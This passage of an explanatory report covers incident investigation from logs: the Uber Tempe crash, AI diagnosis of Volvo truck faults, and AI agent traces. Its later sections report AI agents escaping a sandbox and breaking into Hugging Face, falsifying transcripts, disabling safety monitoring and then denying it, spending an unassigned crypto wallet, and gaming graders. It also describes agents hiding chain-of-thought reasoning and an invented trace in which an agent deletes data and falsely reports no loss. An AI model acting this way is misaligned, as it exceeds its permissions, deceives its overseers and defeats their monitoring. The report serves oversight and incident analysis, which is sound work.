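Investigators relied on interviews, policies and staff records to establish the company's part in the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It could review video of its operators but rarely did. In reviews between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, but investigators found no evidence that anybody had watched this operator's recordings before the crash, though they might have revealed a dangerous habit.

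The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Investigators can't determine from the logs which of these should be called the main cause, because several changes would each probably have saved the pedestrian's life.

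### Automated diagnosis

The NTSB published its conclusions 20 months after the crash. A company that runs driverless trucks every day can't spend that long on each unexplained stop, so Seegers and colleagues tested whether AI models could do part of the investigation for Volvo's haul trucks.

The system starts from a ticket and one vehicle recording, which can run to several gigabytes. Ordinary software first picks out unusual signals and events around the failure, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Several AI analysts then work in separate sessions so that none can see the others' reasoning. One builds a fault tree, which traces the symptom back to the combinations of conditions that could have caused it. Another asks repeated "why" questions and compares where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't. A third traces messages through the source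 code, and a fourth looks for recent code changes that might have caused the fault.

If the ticket contains a theory about the cause, only a fifth analyst sees it, and that analyst must look for evidence both for and against it. This precaution draws on *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), by Riddell and colleagues, which examined AI diagnosis of failures in cloud computing. Across 48,000 simulated runs, fixing on one explanation and failing to revise it were among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis. Finally, the truck system merges similar explanations and ranks them, favouring those that several analysts reached.

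Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents for which Volvo's engineers had already found a fix. They gave it the source code as it stood just before each fix, with all later history removed. For comparison, they also tested a single AI agent with the same model, tools and code.

Both approaches named the faulty file among their top three explanations in most of the 12 incidents, the full system in 10 and the single agent in 8. That finding is more useful than the comparison between them, which is only weak evidence that the full system is better. The full system located the fault more precisely than the single agent in four incidents, less precisely in two, and equally precisely in six. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than two thirds of the time. The full system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, and the single agent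 cost $0.94.

A system can find the right file without explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers who knew the fixes judged the full system's explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, while the other did so in only four. In three incidents, the system pointed to a file or module that the fix changed, but both judges rejected all its explanations. In another, both judges accepted its first explanation even though none of its suggested locations matched the fix, which covered 17 files.

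The judges may have been biased by knowing the answers and perhaps by having worked on the defects. They also didn't rate the single agent's explanations, so the study can't show which approach explains failures better.

One of the system's better results came from a rollover test. A truck was dumping its load on a ramp when a diagnostic stopped it because of its tilt. After a remote restart, it finished dumping at the same angle. The ticket's author suspected the choice of unloading spot. The system found that the restart had created a new tilt guard, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished dumping before then. Three analysts who had not seen the theory reached this explanation independently. The single agent found the right function but missed the role of the restart, which an engineer would need to know to reproduce the fault.

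Ranking explanations by agreement failed for the truck that stopped at the edge of a ramp. Only one analyst found the defect in the terrain software, so the system ranked that explanation third. Agreement between copies of one model is also weaker evidence than agreement between different experts, because the copies have the same training and, here, the same timeline.

That timeline may be the most dependable part of the output. Neither engineer judged any of the 12 timelines misleading, and in eight incidents both found that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area. Those eight include two in which they rejected every explanation. The system is therefore most useful for drafting a timeline and a short list of possible causes for an engineer to test. It did not test its explanations itself, though Seegers and colleagues propose simulating each one in future work.

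### Correlation and intervention

A company with thousands of logs could look for conditions that often precede failures. This is a good way to find possible causes, but it doesn't show that removing those conditions would prevent the failures.

Suppose an AUV has completed 200 missions, half of them in strong currents. A motor-temperature warning appeared on 100 missions, and 17 of those ended in an abort, compared with 8 of the other 100. Better cooling seems likely to help. Separating the missions by current gives a different picture:

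| | Aborts on missions with the warning | Aborts on missions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong current | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Weak current | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In this example, strong currents make the motor work harder, which triggers the heat warning. They also push the vehicle off course, which makes it abort. Whether the current is strong or weak, the abort rate is the same with and without the warning, so better cooling would remove the warnings without preventing the aborts. An analyst could discover this only if somebody had recorded the current.

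An experiment avoids the problem. If the team randomly chooses which missions get the better cooling, strong currents will be about equally common in both groups, even if nobody records them. But experiments need many missions when failures are uncommon. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the abort rate from 12.5 to 6 percent, the team would need more than 300 missions in each group. At the rate the two Boomerang vehicles complete missions, that would take over 25 years. A small team would do better to run the motor hot in a tank and see whether it fails.

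Engineers can simulate a crash again with one condition changed. Volvo had fitted the Tempe car with its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 variations of the movement of the woman the car hit. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber also simulated the crash, using its software from September 2018. That software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

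Both results support the view that better software would have helped, but both companies had an interest in the outcome. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Uber had changed its software after studying this crash, so the new software's success on it is weak evidence of how it would perform in a different one.

Replaying recorded sensor data requires fewer assumptions, but only until the new software behaves differently from the old. Once the simulated car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was, so the recorded images show the road from the wrong position. The pedestrian might also have reacted to the braking. From that point on, the engineer has to simulate both the images and the pedestrian's movements.

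Replaying an incident can also give different results each time. To test whether a command caused harm in a group of robots and AI systems, *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes re-running the incident without that command and checking whether the harm still occurs. An exact replay requires fixed model versions, fixed random seeds and one run at a time, because running several at once can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When the AI model runs on another company's servers and these conditions can't be fixed, the method repeats the replay and estimates how much removing the command reduces the risk of harm.

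Removing one suspected cause at a time can still rule out real causes. Suppose an AUV has both a line around its propeller and a corroded power connector, and either would have stopped the thruster. Removing only the line or repairing only the connector leaves the thruster dead, so this test would rule out both, even though the crew has to fix both before the next dive. Du and Chen also test combinations of causes, and here would assign each a responsibility of one half.

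## Logs of AI software agents

Software agents leave no physical damage to inspect, such as a worn bearing, so investigators depend on logs even more than they do with vehicles. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service, which lets it carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The surrounding software sends the model its instructions and the history of the run. If the model's output contains a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or cost.

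Mistakes by AI software agents can do damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made it unusable by changing the system.

Engineers call the log of a run a trace or transcript. A full trace contains the instructions, the model's outputs, every tool call and its result, the files changed, any human approvals, and the model and software versions. Many logs contain less. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings. Fewer keep the agent's reasoning or permissions, so a trace may show that an agent deleted a folder but not whether it was allowed to.

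The closest equivalent to a fault log is a list of error messages from tools and flags from monitoring software. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. A flag means only that somebody should review the actions, and doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions. The monitor can also miss real problems, so a count of flags is as hard to interpret as a count of REMUS warnings.

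### A short trace and its gaps

In this invented example, a research group asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive that holds years of AUV data. The trace includes the model's name but not its exact version or settings.

| Time | Entry in the trace | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | User's instruction: free up space, but keep all original data | The standing instructions from the company that sells the agent |
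| 10:02:15 | Tool call: count the files in two folders. Result: 412 in "dive_logs_old" and 412 in "dive_logs_backup" | The sizes and contents of the files |
| 10:02:24 | Model output: the folders are identical, so deleting one is safe | Anything else that influenced the choice |
| 10:02:40 | Approval: granted | Who approved, and what they saw on the screen |
| 10:02:41 | Tool call: delete "dive_logs_old". Result: success | Whether the storage company can restore the folder |
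| 10:02:49 | Model output: 180 GB freed, no original data lost | Any check that this was true |

A week later, a scientist can't open an old dive log. Nine files in the backup folder have been empty since a failed copy, and the agent deleted the only good versions.

The trace shows the technical mistake, which is that the agent compared the number of files and never their contents. It doesn't record what the approval screen showed, so it can't establish whether the person approving had a real chance to catch the mistake. They did if the screen named the folder and explained that the agent had compared only the counts, but not if it showed only "Remove duplicates?"

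### How agent logs differ from vehicle logs

A depth reading has a unit and a plausible range, so simple software can test it. The sentence "the folders are identical" has neither, so somebody has to understand it and check it against the files. The same word can also mean different things in different products. An "approved" entry may mean that a person clicked a button in one system and that an automatic rule allowed the action in another. Wang and colleagues warn that converting logs to a common format doesn't make their entries mean the same thing.

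An agent's actions also tend to run through several companies' systems. One company may run the model, a second sell the agent software and a third store the files, each with its own clock and rules on what to keep. Wang and colleagues found that logs cover activity inside one system better than interactions between systems. Du and Chen add that logs made for debugging can't prove who wrote each entry or in what order, or show that entries are missing. They propose a tamper-evident record in which every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on.

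Having several record-keepers can also help an investigation. In September 2026, a group of outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

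Engineers may not be able to reproduce an AI agent's run. A language model usually generates text partly at random, the websites the agent visited may have changed, and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model. These problems can make a suspected fault harder to investigate than one in a thruster, which engineers can test again in a tank.

An agent's log can include an exact copy of everything the language model received, because all of that input passes through the surrounding software. Investigators can then check what input the model received before it produced a particular output. In this respect, an agent's log can be better than any vehicle's, since a camera captures only part of a street.

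### Stated reasons and recorded actions

An agent's log often contains the agent's own account of what it did and why. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and most agents finish with a report to the user.

An agent's own account of an action is weaker evidence than another system's record of it. The account comes from the system whose conduct is in question and may omit some of what influenced the action. The storage company's server logs a deletion whatever the agent writes about it. If agents write "no original data lost" in 95 percent of runs where it is true and in 80 percent of runs where it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the sentence hardly changes the odds that no original data was lost. If the server records 99 percent of real deletions and wrongly records one in 0.1 percent of runs without a deletion, its entry has a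 likelihood ratio of 990.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline, in tests of its Astra model, in how much the chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy institute CSIS, cites work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their reasoning.

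An agent's final report can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during their tasks and that one had then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The company said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts*, 2026).

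Investigators should still consider the agent's written reasoning. A written doubt about whether it had permission is better evidence than a reassurance that it did, because training that rewards a model for appearing obedient would tend to remove such doubts. The doubt shows that the question of permission came up before the agent acted, but not that the reason the agent wrote next led to the action.

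### What a trace is enough for

Wang and colleagues conclude that a log can be sufficient only for a particular question, not in general. In the invented trace, the storage company's records would show which files disappeared, but determining whether the agent had permission to delete them requires a record of its access rights. Without that record, even a trace ten times as long would be no better for determining permission.

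Nobody can faithfully recover evidence that the logger omitted during the run. One system in the survey, Watson, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs when the original log contains none. The reconstruction can give an engineer ideas, but it is an inference made after the event, and anyone who stores it should label it as one. Wang and colleagues suggest deciding what a logger must keep by removing one type of record at a time from known cases and checking whether analysts still reach the right answer.

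Observation alone doesn't prove what caused a failure. A method called DoVer tests a suspected message, instruction or plan by editing it and re-running the steps that follow. For the deleted dive logs, the team could restore a copy of the drive, add an instruction to compare file contents, and run the agent 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without. If the agent deleted the good files 18 times without the instruction and once with it, the missing check was very probably a cause. The method works only where a run can be repeated, which excludes runs with actions the team can't undo, such as sending a payment.

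### Locating the failing step

Failures are harder to diagnose in teams of agents, because one agent's mistake may show up only after others have acted on it. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether software can identify which agent was responsible for a team's failed run and at which step the decisive error occurred. According to Du and Chen, the best methods that use an AI model to judge the log identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step only 14.2 percent of the time.

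The task is difficult partly because readers can disagree about which step was responsible. In the invented trace, one reader might blame the file count at 10:02:15, another the conclusion nine seconds later, and a third the approval. A benchmark that accepts only one answer marks the other two wrong, so Wang and colleagues want tests to allow several responsible steps when the evidence fits more than one. Models have also improved since 2025 and may now score higher.

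Du and Chen developed a replay method, Audita, and tested it themselves on teams of agents solving school mathematics problems. Its error in assigning responsibility was about a third of that of AI judges. In simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the judges always blamed someone and Audita never did. Audita can fully clear an agent only if all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel.

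### The Hugging Face incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in an internal test of hacking skills and should have been working separately and offline. Instead, they coordinated on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and reached the internet. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

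OpenAI was able to reconstruct the events afterwards from the records, back to a first message on 12 May. The security alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, 68 days later. A team inside the company had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed or how important it was.

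OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads agents' reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since used lessons from the incident to make them better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

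Many agents went on for days after obtaining the answer to their task by cheating. Their actions alone would not have explained why, but their written reasoning and messages show that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, which investigators could learn only from OpenAI's own knowledge of the scorer.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Even this large record had serious limits:

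- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The set as a whole covered a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board.
- Agents had falsified parts of more than 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones may have escaped notice.
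- Nobody could re-run the main model. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.
- AI agents did most of the reading and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing, and they ran on a model that had itself taken part in the attack.

Some of the events remain unexplained. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them but could not confirm it.

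The larger gap is why the model behaved this way at all. OpenAI found that similar cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. The company says this "may have contributed" to the behaviour. This hypothesis, drawn from old records, is reasonable, but Wijk and colleagues could not test it because their agreed scope did not cover the behaviour's origins in training.

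OpenAI's strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment testing how readily a model compromises infrastructure during these hacking tasks. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. Because the software and instructions changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed, or where the behaviour came from.

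### OpenAI's other disclosures

In September 2026 OpenAI published six more incidents of agents going rogue, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total was 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

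In a test on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, in order to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September. The chain of thought includes a question about permission, then the argument that the wallet's details were public, and later a description of the funds as "effectively abandoned". The log therefore rules out the excuse that the question of permission never arose, but it can't show whether those arguments led to the payment.

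Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. The question of whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in its reasoning. An AI grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem, so anyone using the grades as a fault log would have missed much of this behaviour. In October a different grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation, so records that one AI model makes about another also need checking.

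Outsiders usually see much less than this. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources and notes that the published material often lacks the detail needed to grade or interpret them easily. When the company responsible discloses incidents, it also decides which cases to describe and how fully.

### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act sets legal minimums for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Three articles deal with logs:

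- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after sale, and to supervising it in use.
- Article 19 requires providers, who develop the system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, particularly on data protection.
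- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must also monitor how it operates.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the recording obligation, although Du and Chen write that it is already in force. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

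The articles don't specify whether an agent's log must include the model's chain of thought or the full text it received. They also cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. If a recruitment agent deleted an application from another company's server, that company's record could be the best evidence, and these articles might not require anyone to keep it.

Logs kept for six months would still have existed when OpenAI discovered the three June incidents in August or September, but they might be gone by the time an applicant learns, after eight months, that an agent rejected them by mistake.

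The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so these duties would not have covered the tests behind the Hugging Face incident. The transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover such events either, according to Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, who also told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

### What investigators want access to

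*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep and hand to investigators on request. This division is sensible because a report may circulate widely and a full trace can contain a customer's private documents. Information about which tools the system used and about its chain of thought matters more for agents than for other AI systems.

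METR's requests go further, according to The Decoder, a news site. It wants independent investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- see complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also proposes retraining the model without parts of its training data and studying how the resulting model behaves. This could directly test OpenAI's explanation for the July incident, but retraining a large model would be very expensive.

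Wijk and colleagues had only part of this access. They received transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the main model or search the company's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They help readers judge the effect of this control by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

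### Privacy and cost

An agent's trace can be far more intrusive than a vehicle's. An agent that manages someone's email may copy whole messages into its log, along with passwords and medical details. AgentLeak, a study in Wang and colleagues' survey, found that messages between agents can expose sensitive information that never appears in the final output, so deleting the final output from the log doesn't solve the problem.

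One compromise is to keep a bare list of actions for years and the full text for a few months, with strict limits on who can read it. Later investigators will then know what the agent did but have little evidence of why. Wang and colleagues suggest that a logger could record more detail once it detects suspicious behaviour. That would reduce privacy risks and storage, but the steps that led up to the suspicion would be missing, as they are with a crash recorder that has a short window.

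Storing the text costs little. Models process text in units called tokens, and a million tokens of English take up about 4 megabytes. At 5 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Reading them costs far more. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in computing credits in six days, or about $300 per transcript if the cost of analysing the message board is included.

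A company that runs millions of tasks can't spend that much on each one. It could store every trace and have cheaper software check them, starting with those in which an agent spent money, deleted data or contacted an outside system. For the most serious incidents, it would also need to keep a runnable copy of the model and its tools, which takes much more space than the trace and needs tight security if the model is dangerous.
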